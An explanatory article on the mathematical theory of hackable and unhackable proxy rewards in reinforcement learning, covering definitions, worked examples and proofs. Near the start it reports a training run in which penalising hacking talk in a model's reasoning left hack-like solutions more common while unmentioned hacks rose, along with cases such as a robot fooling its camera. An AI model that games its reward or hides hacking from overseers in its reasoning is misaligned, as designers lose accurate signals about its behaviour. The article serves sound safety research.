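# When is a proxy reward safe to optimise? Formal results on hackable and unhackable rewards

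## What does it mean for a proxy reward to be hackable?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. A reward function scores the system's actions, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to increase those scores. Designers can seldom write down the *true reward*, a function that captures everything they want, so they usually train on a *proxy reward* that approximates it. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy score rises while performance on the true reward falls. Since 2022, researchers have built a mathematical theory of when this can happen, starting with a definition of a hackable proxy.

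In October 2026, Google published an example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before answering. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted on the forum LessWrong in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that vocabulary to do with hacking became 61% rarer over the course of training, while features of the solutions that tend to accompany reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without visibility of the reasoning, the model's talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which points to the penalty as the cause. This was one small run that fed into no production model, and the 26% counts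 features associated with hacking, not confirmed hacks. Still, anyone who tracked only the penalised vocabulary would have seen an improvement while the behaviour itself got worse.

The pattern has long been known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart and his 1975 paper on British monetary management. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the usual wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, describe a simulated boat that circled to collect power-ups instead of racing, and a robot that fooled its learned reward by placing itself between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp. Manheim and Garrabrant sorted the mechanisms behind Goodhart's law into four types in 2018, and Krakovna and colleagues published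 an extensive list of gamed objectives in 2020. In 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested hand-made proxies and found reward hacking in five of nine settings. But nobody had a definition precise enough to tell whether a proxy could go wrong at all before anyone trained on it.

### Policies, returns and visit counts

The theory models a task as a *Markov decision process*. This consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the probability of starting in each state, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

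A *policy* π gives the probability of each action in each state. It is *deterministic* if all these probabilities are 0 or 1. A reward that arrives t steps after the start is multiplied by γᵗ, so later rewards count for less. The *return* of a policy, J(π), is the expected sum of these discounted rewards when following π.

There is a second way to compute the return, and the later proofs depend on it. For each state and action, add up the probability that the policy is in that state and takes that action at step 0, at step 1 and so on, with the step-t probability multiplied by γᵗ:

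F(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(state s and action a at step t)

These numbers are the policy's *occupancy measure*, or visit counts. The expected reward at step t is the sum, over all states and actions, of the probability of that state and action times its reward. Discount each step, collect the terms that share a state and an action, and the return becomes

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

with the sum running over all states and actions. This is a dot product: multiply two lists of numbers entry by entry and add the results.

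Skalse and colleagues use a small environment that makes the formula easy to check. It has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, "go to 0" and "go to 1", which always succeed. The system starts in either state with probability one half, and γ is also one half. Staying in state 0 earns a reward of 0, moving from 0 to 1 earns 3, moving from 1 to 0 earns 2, and staying in state 1 earns 1. There are four deterministic policies.

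| Policy | Stay in 0 (reward 0) | Move 0 to 1 (reward 3) | Move 1 to 0 (reward 2) | Stay in 1 (reward 1) | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Stay put | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always go to 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Switch every time | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

In the first row, the system is in each state with probability one half at step 0, which adds 0.5 to "stay in 0" and 0.5 to "move 1 to 0". It then stays in state 0, so the remaining steps add ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 to "stay in 0". The return is 1.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. For the switching policy, adding up the discounted rewards step by step gives the same answer as the dot product. Starting in state 0, the rewards are 3, 2, 3, 2, …, and their discounted sum is 16/3. Starting in state 1, the sum is 14/3, so the average is 5.

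Each row of visit counts sums to 1/(1 − γ) = 2, so multiplying a row by 1 − γ gives a probability distribution.

Geometrically, each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, each reward function is a direction, and the return measures how far along that direction the point lies. Reward functions therefore cannot produce every possible ranking of policies. For example, the visit counts of the two "always" policies add up to exactly 1.5 times those of "stay put" plus 0.5 times those of "switch". The returns must obey the same equation under *any* reward function (here 1 + 3 = 1.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5), so no reward function can make both "always" policies beat both of the others. Constraints like this make it possible to prove theorems about proxies, but they are also the reason many of those theorems are discouraging.

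### The definition

Skalse and colleagues define hackability as a relation between two reward functions, given an environment and a *policy set*, the collection of policies under consideration. R₁ and R₂ are *hackable* if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward R₁ and a true reward R₂ are hackable if the set of policies contains a π and a π′ such that changing from π to π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If the set contains no such policies, the two reward functions are *unhackable*. Google's training run fits the hackable pattern if we treat the penalty alone as the proxy and the absence of hacking as the goal, with π as the model at the start of training and π′ as the model at the end.

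Both inequalities are strict, so ties don't make a proxy hackable. An unhackable proxy can give equal returns to two policies when one has a higher true return, or different returns to two policies whose true returns are equal.

Two kinds of proxy are unhackable for simple reasons. A reward function is *trivial* on a policy set if every policy in the set has the same return under it. A trivial proxy can never reverse the true reward's ranking of two policies, but it also gives training no basis for preferring one policy in the set to another. Two reward functions are *equivalent* if they rank all the policies in the set identically. A proxy equivalent to the true reward is safe, but a designer who could write one down would have little need for a proxy. Any useful cases lie between these two, where the proxy keeps some information about the true reward and loses some.

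Equivalence depends only on how reward functions rank policies, so two equivalent reward functions can assign quite different rewards. *Potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell studied in 1999, is one way to produce them. Choose a number Φ for each state, then add γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward. In the two-state example, let Φ be 1 in state 0 and −1 in state 1. The rewards 0, 3, 2 and 1 become −0.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 1.5. Moving from 1 to 0 now earns more than moving from 0 to 1, where before it earned less. The returns of the four policies are still 1, 1, 3 and 5 (see the table), because the additions cancel along any path except for the starting term, which averages to zero here.

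The numerical distance between a proxy and the true reward is a poor guide to whether the proxy is hackable. Wang and colleagues define a "proxy gap" as the true score of an output minus its proxy score. If the proxy is twice the true reward, this gap is non-zero almost everywhere, but the two functions are equivalent and no hacking is possible.

The definition also covers *reward tampering*, in which a system interferes with the sensors or memory that produce its reward. Some researchers distinguish this from gaming a reward that works as designed. Skalse and colleagues find that distinction imprecise because, if the model's states include the condition of the sensors, a reward function can in principle penalise tampering like any other behaviour. A proxy that fails to do so is then hackable in the ordinary sense.

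### A cleaning robot with three rooms

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a household robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean: the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. Each room has a reward, and the return is the sum of the rewards for the rooms cleaned. If only deterministic policies are allowed, the robot has eight options. Because the choice takes a single step, a list of three zeros and ones marking the cleaned rooms can replace the visit counts. The table gives the return of each option under five reward functions, written in the order attic, bedroom, kitchen.

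| Rooms cleaned | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1.5, 2) | (1, 1.5, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Attic, bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Attic, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Bedroom, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

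Suppose first that all rooms matter equally, so the true reward is (1, 1, 1), but the designer forgets the kitchen and uses the proxy (1, 1, 0). This pair is unhackable. For one option to score higher than another on the proxy, it must include at least one more room out of the attic and bedroom. The other option can make up for this only by including the kitchen, which is worth 1, so it can equal the first option's true reward but never exceed it.

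An unhackable proxy can still do harm. The proxy gives its top score of 2 both to cleaning everything and to cleaning all but the kitchen. A robot that maximises it may well leave the kitchen dirty and end with a true return of 2 out of a possible 3. It could also switch from the better plan to the worse one during training, because the guarantee covers only changes that strictly raise the proxy return, and this change leaves it the same.

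If the designer also forgets the bedroom, the proxy becomes (1, 0, 0) and the pair is hackable. The policy of cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 2, while the policy of cleaning only the attic has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy return but lowers the true return.

A designer might instead include every room but ignore the differences between them. Suppose the true reward is (1, 1.5, 2) and the proxy is (1, 1, 1), which counts rooms. Hacking would require some set of rooms to have a higher true reward than a larger set. The best single room, the kitchen, is worth 2, which is less than the 2.5 for the worst two rooms together. The best two rooms are worth 3.5, which is less than the 4.5 for all three. The pair is therefore unhackable.

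If the kitchen's true value rises to 3 and the proxy stays the same, "clean the kitchen" has a true return of 3 and a proxy return of 1, while "clean the attic and the bedroom" has a true return of 2.5 and a proxy return of 2. Switching from the first policy to the second now raises the proxy return but lowers the true return, so the pair of rewards is hackable. It becomes hackable once the kitchen's value exceeds 2.5, the combined value of the other two rooms, even though the proxy and the order of the rooms by true value are unchanged.

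From these cases Skalse and colleagues draw a rule of thumb: a proxy can leave out details as long as they matter less, all together, than any single detail that remains. The rule works when the remaining rooms have equal value, but it can fail otherwise. For example, if the true reward for the attic, bedroom and kitchen is (1, 1.1, 0.5) and the proxy is (1, 1.1, 0), the rule allows the omission because the kitchen is worth only half as much as the attic. Yet "clean the bedroom" beats "clean the attic and the kitchen" on the proxy, by 1.1 to 1, and loses on the true reward, by 1.1 to 1.5. The omitted rooms must together be worth no more than the smallest nonzero *difference* in proxy reward between any two options, which can be tiny even when every included room is important. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no simple recipe, and that in general one has to check that the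 proxy and the true reward never rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders.

### Symmetry, transitivity and the path of training

Hackability is symmetric. Swapping π and π′ in the definition swaps the roles of the two reward functions, so a proxy is hackable with respect to the true reward exactly when the true reward is hackable with respect to the proxy. This seems odd at first, because training optimises only one of them. However, Skalse and colleagues point out that considering only sequences of policies along which the proxy return rises would give an equivalent definition, since π followed by π′ is already such a sequence.

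They regard the symmetry as the main reason the definition may be too strict. A robot trained to wash dishes could, in principle, follow some elaborate policy that solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty. That policy has a low proxy return and a very high true return, and including it in the policy set is enough to make the pair hackable. But training on dishes is very unlikely to reach that policy, so there is no true return to lose by moving away from it. *Simple* behaviours with low proxy return and high true return are more of a concern, because a system may learn them early, which would lead its designers to trust the proxy, and then abandon them as training continues.

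Unhackability is not transitive. A may be unhackable with B, and B with C, while A and C are hackable. Skalse and colleagues show this with a trivial reward as B. A trivial reward is unhackable with every reward, so transitivity would make every pair of reward functions unhackable. The cleaning robot gives an example in which B is not trivial. The reward (1, 1, 1) is unhackable with (1, 1, 0) and, by the same argument, with (0, 1, 1). But (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) are hackable, because the first ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning only the kitchen and the second reverses that order. A designer who simplifies a reward in several steps, each unhackable with the one before, therefore cannot assume that the final reward is unhackable with the original.

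The definition makes no assumptions about the learning algorithm, including where training starts, which policies it passes through or whether it finds the best one. Skalse and colleagues chose this approach because they considered deep reinforcement learning poorly understood and its results highly variable from run to run. Better optimisation can also change behaviour abruptly. They cite Half-Cheetah, a simulated running creature that learned to cartwheel and exceeded earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator. An unhackable proxy is safe against such surprises because, if one policy has a higher proxy return than another, its true return is at least as high, however training reached it.

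Knowing that a proxy is hackable gives a designer rather little information. It means that the policy set contains a change of policy that raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, but training may never make that change. Summaries of the definition often omit this point. Wang and colleagues, for instance, describe hackability as the regime in which optimising the proxy strictly decreases true performance, which is a claim about the outcome of training. Successful training runs, however many, cannot prove that a pair is unhackable, although a single observed case of hacking proves that it is hackable.

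Skalse and colleagues suggest two ways to loosen the definition. One is to ignore reversals in which the true returns differ by no more than some tolerance ε. With ε = 0.5, the robot that counts rooms when the kitchen is worth 3 would pass, since its worst reversal lowers the true return by exactly 0.5, while the robot rewarded only for the attic would still fail, with a loss of 1. The other is to weight reversals by the probability that training encounters them, which requires assumptions about training that the original definition avoids. Later work instead defined hacking by the correlation between the two rewards under a trusted starting policy.

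A designer can also change whether a pair of reward functions is hackable by changing the set of available policies. If the attic-only robot's battery lasts for one room at most, the policy "clean the bedroom and the kitchen" is no longer available. Every remaining policy that cleans a room then has a true return of 1, and the hackable pair becomes unhackable. Adding policies can make an unhackable pair hackable, because each new policy adds comparisons and removes none. The two safe proxies in the cleaning example are unhackable because the robot has only eight deterministic policies to choose from. Almost no useful proxy remains unhackable once the robot can also choose among those policies at random, with any probabilities.

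## Why is almost no useful proxy unhackable when every policy is allowed?

Suppose the cleaning robot can choose among its eight options at random, with any probabilities. Its expected return is then the sum, over the three rooms, of each room's reward times the probability that the robot cleans that room. The true reward (1, 1, 1) and the proxy (1, 1, 0) were unhackable when the robot had only deterministic policies, but they are now hackable. If the robot always cleans only the kitchen, its true return is 1 and its proxy return is 0. If it instead cleans only the attic with probability 0.1 and otherwise does nothing, its return is 0.1 under both rewards. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

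The proxy that counts rooms is hackable too. Suppose the true reward is (1, 1.5, 2) and the proxy is (1, 1, 1). Switching from always cleaning only the kitchen to always cleaning the attic, and also cleaning the bedroom with probability 0.1, raises the proxy return from 1 to 1.1 but lowers the true return from 2 to 1.15.

A deterministic robot can raise its proxy return only by whole rooms, and in these two examples each increase brings enough true reward to prevent a loss of true return. A robot that can choose at random can raise its proxy return by a tiny amount while giving up something of much greater true value.

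### The theorem

Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every proxy fails in this way. Their Theorem 1 holds in any environment with finitely many states and actions in which every state is reachable:

*If a policy set contains an open set, then two reward functions that are both non-trivial on the policy set can be unhackable only if they are equivalent on it.*

A set of policies is *open* if, for each policy in it, every sufficiently small change to the action probabilities gives another policy in the set. The policies that give every action a positive probability in every state form an open set. The set of all policies contains this open set, so the theorem applies to it (Corollary 1 of the paper). If every policy is allowed, a pair of reward functions is unhackable exactly when the two are equivalent or at least one is trivial, so a proxy cannot keep some of the true reward's distinctions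 and safely drop others.

A reward function and its double are equivalent and therefore unhackable, even if neither is constant, so the shorter version of this result that many readers know is wrong. The paper's abstract states that two reward functions "can only be unhackable if one of them is constant", and *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) repeats the claim with "if and only if". Skalse's later summary for the AI Alignment Forum, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, gives the correct statement. Even a trivial reward need not be constant. In the two-state environment, suppose staying in state 0 earns −0.5, moving from 0 to 1 earns −1.5, moving from 1 to 0 earns 1.5 and staying in state 1 earns 0.5. These rewards differ, yet every policy has a return of 0.

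For the randomised cleaning robot with true reward (1, 1, 1), the only nontrivial unhackable proxies are (c, c, c) with c positive. Even (1, 1, 0.99) is hackable, because switching from always cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning only the attic with probability 0.995 raises the proxy return from 0.99 to 0.995 but lowers the true return from 1 to 0.995. A proxy learned from data would have to get the ratios between the rooms' rewards exactly right.

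The result depends on returns being linear in the visit counts. Skalse's summary notes that among functions in general, one can easily be a safe simplification of another. For example, let f(x) be 0 for negative x and x for positive x, and let g(x) be the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that rises everywhere. The two functions never rank a pair of inputs in strictly opposite orders, although f ignores every difference between negative numbers. Returns cannot behave like f, because a linear function that is flat in one region is flat everywhere.

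Rounding off a reward therefore also produces a hackable proxy. Skalse and colleagues consider an agent on a line whose true reward is a smooth bell curve and whose proxy is a step function that roughly follows it. As an illustration, suppose positions A, B and C have true rewards of 10, 4 and 0, and proxy rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The proxy never reverses the order of two positions. But suppose an agent at B can either stay there or move to A or C with equal probability. Staying gives a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 4, while moving gives an expected proxy reward of 0.5 and an expected true reward of 5. Staying therefore scores higher on the proxy even though moving has the higher expected true reward.

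### Mixing the best policy with the worst

The policies considered above are *stationary*, which means they depend only on the current state. The proof is easiest for *non-stationary* policies, whose action probabilities may depend on everything that has happened so far.

Suppose R₁ and R₂ are unhackable and neither is trivial. We first show that some policy is best under both rewards. Each reward has at least one best policy because the environment is finite. Let a be best under R₁ and b be best under R₂. If no policy were best under both, then b would not be best under R₁ and a would not be best under R₂, so J₁(b) < J₁(a) and J₂(a) < J₂(b). Switching from b to a would then raise J₁ and lower J₂, making the pair hackable, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument with the inequalities reversed gives a policy that is worst under both.

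Because neither reward is trivial, we can rescale each one so that the shared best policy has a return of 1 and the shared worst policy has a return of 0, without changing the rankings. For any λ between 0 and 1, let π_λ be the mixture that picks the best policy with probability λ or the worst with probability 1 − λ at the start, then follows it throughout. Its return is λ under both rewards.

Suppose some policy π has a return of 0.3 under R₁ and 0.7 under R₂. The mixture with λ = 0.5, halfway between these two returns, has a return of 0.5 under both rewards. This is higher than π's return under R₁ but lower than π's return under R₂, so the pair is hackable, which again contradicts the assumption.

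The same argument works whenever a policy's rescaled returns under R₁ and R₂ differ, because the mixture with λ halfway between the two returns produces a reversal. So if R₁ and R₂ are unhackable, every policy must have the same rescaled return under both, and the two rewards are equivalent.

### The geometric proof for stationary policies

Mixing two policies by picking one at random and sticking to it usually gives a policy that is not stationary, and it differs from averaging their action probabilities. In a hallway example from Skalse and colleagues, mixing "always go left" with "always go right" means picking a direction once and keeping to it, while averaging their action probabilities means choosing again at every step.

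In the two-state environment with rewards of 0, 3, 2 and 1, the policies "always go to 0" and "always go to 1" have returns of 1 and 3. Tossing a coin once at the start to choose between them gives a return of 2, while tossing a coin at every step gives a return of 3.

Visit counts get around this problem. Averaging the visit counts of the two "always" policies gives 0.75 for staying in state 0, 0.25 for each of the two moves, and 0.75 for staying in state 1. A stationary policy that stays where it is with probability 0.75 has the same visit counts. For any mixture, some stationary policy has the same visit counts, so the mixing argument extends to the set of all stationary policies. The theorem also covers much smaller policy sets, for which Skalse and colleagues reason directly about the geometry of visit counts.

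The argument starts by counting the dimensions along which visit counts can vary. The visits to each state must equal its starting probability plus γ times the visits to actions that lead there. These rules, one for each state, confine the visit counts to a flat subspace. The two-state environment has four visit counts and two rules, which leaves two free dimensions. A policy there also has two free numbers, the probability of going to state 1 from each state. In general, with |S| states and |A| actions, the visit counts and the policies both have |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions.

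If a policy gives every action a positive probability, it visits every state, and its visit counts determine it, because the probability of an action in a state is the visits to that action divided by the total visits to the state. So within an open set of such policies, no two share the same visit counts. The map from policies to visit counts is also continuous. A continuous one-to-one map between spaces of equal dimension takes open sets to open sets, by a standard theorem of topology called invariance of domain. So a small enough step from the visit counts of any policy in the open set, in *any* direction within the flat subspace, leads to the visit counts of another policy in the set.

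Each reward function has a direction in this subspace, along which its return rises fastest. Any part of the reward that points out of the subspace adds the same amount to every policy's return and can be ignored. Scale the two directions to length 1 and call them u₁ and u₂. Neither is zero to begin with, because neither reward is trivial. Now take a small step in the direction v = u₁ − u₂. The first return changes in proportion to

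u₁ · v = 1 − u₁ · u₂

and the second in proportion to

u₂ · v = u₁ · u₂ − 1.

The dot product of two lists of length 1 is less than 1 unless the lists are identical. So if the two directions differ, the step raises the first return and lowers the second, and the pair is hackable. (Skalse and colleagues make the same argument using surfaces of equal return, which cross if the directions are not parallel.) If the directions coincide, J₂ equals J₁ times a positive constant, plus another constant, for every policy, so the two rewards are equivalent. Because returns are linear, this conclusion extends from the open set to the whole policy set.

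For the cleaning robot, we can use the three cleaning probabilities in place of the visit counts. The proxy (1, 1, 0) has the direction (0.707, 0.707, 0), and the true reward (1, 1, 1) has the direction (0.577, 0.577, 0.577). Subtracting the second direction from the first gives (0.130, 0.130, −0.577). If the robot initially cleans each room with probability 0.5, adding a tenth of this difference changes the probabilities to 0.513 for the attic and the bedroom and 0.442 for the kitchen. The proxy return rises from 1 to 1.026, and the true return falls from 1.5 to 1.468.

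### Nearly optimal and nearly deterministic policies

Corollary 2 of Skalse and colleagues shows that Theorem 1 still applies under two restrictions meant to leave out policies that no competent training algorithm would produce. The first keeps only policies whose return is within some fixed margin of the best. The second keeps only policies that are almost deterministic, meaning that in every state they take some action with probability at least δ, where δ is less than 1. The theorem applies because the remaining policies contain an open set, however small the margin and however close δ is to 1.

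Suppose the robot may use only policies whose proxy return is within 0.1 of the maximum, which is 2 for the proxy (1, 1, 0). One such policy cleans the attic and the bedroom with probability 0.96 each and always cleans the kitchen. Its proxy return is 1.92 and its true return is 2.92. Another cleans the attic and the bedroom with probability 0.98 each and never cleans the kitchen. Its proxy and true returns are both 1.96. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy return by 0.04 and lowers the true return by 0.96. Requiring a high proxy return doesn't ensure that the robot cleans the kitchen, because the proxy gives no reward for cleaning it.

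The reversal at the start of this section involves only nearly deterministic policies. The kitchen policy is fully deterministic, and the mostly idle policy picks "clean nothing" with probability 0.9. If δ is 0.99, cleaning the attic with probability 0.01 still produces the reversal.

The proof for nearly deterministic policies follows the same idea. It starts from a deterministic policy and adds a little randomness, so that every action has a positive probability but one action in each state still has a probability above δ. Every small enough change to this policy stays within the restricted set. (The published proof swaps two probabilities at this point, but this does not affect the result.) For nearly optimal policies, the proof starts from an optimal policy instead. The return changes continuously with the action probabilities, so adding little enough randomness lowers it by less than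 the permitted margin.

According to Skalse's summary, the theorem also covers the set of policies close to a given base policy. Limiting how far training can move the policy from that base is therefore not enough to make a proxy unhackable, though it may support weaker guarantees. Skalse and colleagues describe the policy sets the theorem covers as having "volume" in policy space. A finite list of policies has no volume, which is why the deterministic cleaning robot could have useful unhackable proxies.

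### A second proof, which also covers errors in the model of the environment

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (May 2026) gave another proof while studying a related problem. Many AI systems plan or train inside a *world model*, a learned approximation of how the environment responds to actions. The world model can be wrong even when the reward function is exactly right. The paper calls two models of an environment *exploitable* if one policy has a higher return than another under the first model but a lower return under the second. This is the definition of hackability with environment models in place of reward functions.

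A small error in a world model can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose a system earns a reward of 1 at every step it spends in a good state, with discount factor γ = 0.9, and can't return once it leaves. One action is safe, and the other has a 1% chance of leaving at each step. Always taking the safe action has a return of 10, and always taking the risky one about 9.17. A world model that swaps the two actions ranks the risky policy higher, although none of its transition probabilities is off by more than one percentage point.

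The geometric proof does not carry over to this problem. It treats a policy as one point, with each reward function as a direction, but two models of the environment can assign different visit counts to the same policy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore works with the return as a function of the action probabilities. This function is *rational*, meaning that it is one polynomial divided by another. In the two-state environment with rewards of 0, 3, 2 and 1, let p be the probability of going to state 1 from state 0, and q the probability of going to state 1 from state 1. The return is

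J = (2 + 13p − q − 8pq) / (2 + p − q).

Setting p and q to 0 or 1 gives the familiar returns of 1, 1, 3 and 5.

The *gradient* of a return at a policy is the direction in which a small change to the action probabilities raises the return fastest. If the gradients of two returns J₁ and J₂ point in different directions at some policy in the open set, a small step from that policy can raise J₁ and lower J₂, which produces a reversal.

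The remaining possibility is that the gradients point the same way throughout the open set. An equation between rational functions that holds throughout a small region holds wherever the functions are defined, so the gradients are parallel at every policy that gives all actions a positive probability. They are never zero at these policies, so they cannot switch from pointing the same way to pointing in opposite directions. Any two policies with equal J₁ can be connected by a path along which J₁ is constant, and because the gradients are parallel, J₂ is constant along that path too. J₂ therefore depends only on J₁ and rises with it, so the two rank all policies identically.

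This argument applies equally to changes in the reward function and changes in the environment model. It yields Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues as a special case, and it shows that any two environment models are exploitable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The same holds for nearly optimal and nearly deterministic policies. Even a designer who wrote down the true reward would therefore lack a full guarantee if the system trained in an imperfect simulator. The proof partly depends on the earlier one, since it uses the result that visit counts and policies determine each other within an open set.

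Reward hacking and model exploitation are related but not interchangeable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that for any exploitable pair of models, there is a second reward function that reverses the ranking of the same two policies in a single environment. The converse is false. For example, if a reward function gives 1 for a particular action in every state, a policy that always takes that action has the same return however the environment responds, so no wrong environment model can rank it below a policy that never takes the action, although a wrong reward function can.

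### Is the definition too strict?

The theorem shows only that a bad pair of policies exists. Suppose training adjusts three separate cleaning probabilities, each starting at 0.5, in whatever direction raises the proxy (1, 1, 0). The probabilities for the attic and the bedroom rise to 1, while the kitchen's stays at 0.5 because the kitchen has no effect on the proxy. The true return rises from 1.5 to 2.5 and never falls on the way, so this training process never hacks the proxy, even though the proxy is hackable. A different process might. For example, if the robot used one neural network for all three rooms, learning to clean the attic and the bedroom could make it neglect the kitchen.

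Under the theorem, even a reversal that hardly matters makes a proxy hackable. The table compares four proxies for the true reward (1, 1, 1) when the robot can act at random.

| Proxy | Verdict | True return that a rise in the proxy can cost |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2) | Unhackable | None |
| (1, 1, 0.99) | Hackable | Less than 0.01 |
| (1, 1, 0) | Hackable | Less than 1 |
| (−1, −1, −1) | Hackable | Up to 3 |

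The definition puts a proxy that is off by 1% for one room in the same class as one that rewards the robot for leaving the house dirty. When almost every proxy is hackable, the label does little to help choose between them.

Skalse and colleagues accept much of this objection, calling their definition "arguably too strict". They also note that they considered only finite environments and rewards that depend on the current state and action. They defend the strict definition on the grounds that its consequences are an important starting point for further theory. A more substantial argument, from Skalse's summary, is that unhackability is exactly the condition under which a proxy can never give an AI system an incentive to reduce the true reward, so a weaker definition has to give up part of that guarantee.

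Later researchers have generally kept the definition while looking for alternatives. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes it as canonical and "particularly strict", and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* still restated it in November 2026. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan proposed a replacement in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They call a proxy hackable only if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than a trusted base policy. Under their definition, a good proxy can be badly wrong about situations that the base policy rarely or never reaches. Other work still compares all policies but tolerates small reversals.

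Skalse and colleagues draw some strong lessons from their result despite its limits, including one about rewards for narrow tasks. If a designer rewards a system only for washing dishes, that reward is a proxy for everything people value. It is neither trivial nor equivalent to those broader values, so the two are hackable. Skalse and colleagues infer that a reward function must encode broad human values or risk being hacked, and that encoding them may be intractable. The first claim is safe only as a statement about risk, as the earlier example of the dishwashing robot and climate change showed.

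Skalse and colleagues' other lesson is that rewards learned from data, such as models trained to predict which of two outputs a person will prefer, are almost certain to be hackable. Even a small error will very probably change how some policies are ranked. They also say that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized". This goes further than the theorem, which rules out a guarantee of safety but does not predict harm. They observed in 2022 that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice with some care.

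Their more modest practical advice is to use a learned reward to train a policy in a safe and controlled setting, then validate the policy itself before deploying it. They also list alternatives to maximising a reward, including learning from demonstrations, adding explicit constraints, and *quantilizers*, which choose at random from the best-scoring fraction of the actions that a trusted policy might take. Developers who still maximise an imperfect reward can prevent hacking by limiting how far they optimise it or which policies the system can adopt.

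## For which limited sets of policies do unhackable proxies exist?

Theorem 1 rules out useful unhackable proxies on any policy set that contains an open set, but a finite list of policies contains none. Skalse and colleagues proved that such proxies nearly always exist on finite sets. With a condition that a later paper added, their Theorem 2 reads:

*Take any finite policy set whose visit counts do not all lie on one line, and any reward function R₁. Then there is a non-trivial reward function R₂ that is unhackable with R₁ but not equivalent to it.*

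The proof changes R₁ gradually until some ranking is about to reverse. The two-state environment shows how this works. As before, staying in state 0 earns 0, moving from 0 to 1 earns 3, and moving from 1 to 0 earns 2. Suppose the true reward for staying in state 1 is 2, and the proxy can differ only in that reward. The table gives the returns of the four deterministic policies.

| Proxy reward for staying in 1 | Always go to 0 | Stay put | Always go to 1 | Switch every time | Compared with the true reward |
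|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 5 | Hackable |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | Unhackable, with one tie |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 5 | Identical |
| 7/3 | 1 | 2.33 | 5 | 5 | Unhackable, with one tie |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 5 | Hackable |

As the number falls from 2, the return of "stay put" drops towards that of "always go to 0". The two policies tie at 1, and their order reverses below 1. At exactly 1, no ranking has reversed, so the proxy is unhackable. It is not equivalent to the true reward, because it ties these two policies and the true reward does not. Raising the number to 7/3 produces another such proxy, in which "always go to 1" ties with "switch every time".

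The general proof follows a path from R₁ to −R₁, the reward function that reverses every ranking. Returns change continuously along the path, so two policies must tie before their order can reverse. A finite set has finitely many pairs of policies, so some tie comes first, and the reward function at that point is R₂. An infinite set may have no first tie, because however small the change in the reward, some pair of policies may have returns close enough for that change to reverse their order.

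The path must also avoid trivial reward functions, because a tie among all the policies would be useless. The straight line from R₁ to −R₁ fails because it passes through the reward that is zero everywhere, so the proof needs another path. The original version of the theorem did not account for a case in which every path passes through a trivial reward function.

### The correction of May 2026

Skalse and colleagues required only that the set contain two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* showed that this is not enough.

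Suppose a set contains only two policies, π and π′, and the true reward ranks π above π′. A proxy that also ranks π higher is equivalent to the true reward on this set. A proxy that ranks π′ higher makes the two rewards hackable, and a proxy that gives both policies the same return is trivial on this set. No proxy can keep some of the true reward's distinctions and drop others, because there is only one distinction.

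The same problem arises in larger sets if all the visit counts lie on one line. Suppose a robot can clean the kitchen never, half the time or always, and can do nothing else. The return rises with the probability of cleaning if the reward for cleaning is positive, falls if it is negative, and is the same for all three policies if it is zero. No reward function can therefore make only two of the policies tie. The paper's Proposition 2 states that two non-trivial reward functions are either equivalent or hackable on any policy set with collinear visit counts.

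A reward function is trivial if it is perpendicular to every difference between the policies' visit counts. If all those differences point along one line, the trivial rewards satisfy a single equation and form a hyperplane that divides the space of reward functions in two. R₁ and −R₁ lie on opposite sides, so every path between them crosses the hyperplane. If the differences point in at least two independent directions, the trivial rewards must satisfy at least two independent equations. In three dimensions, two such equations leave only a line, which a path from R₁ to −R₁ can go around.

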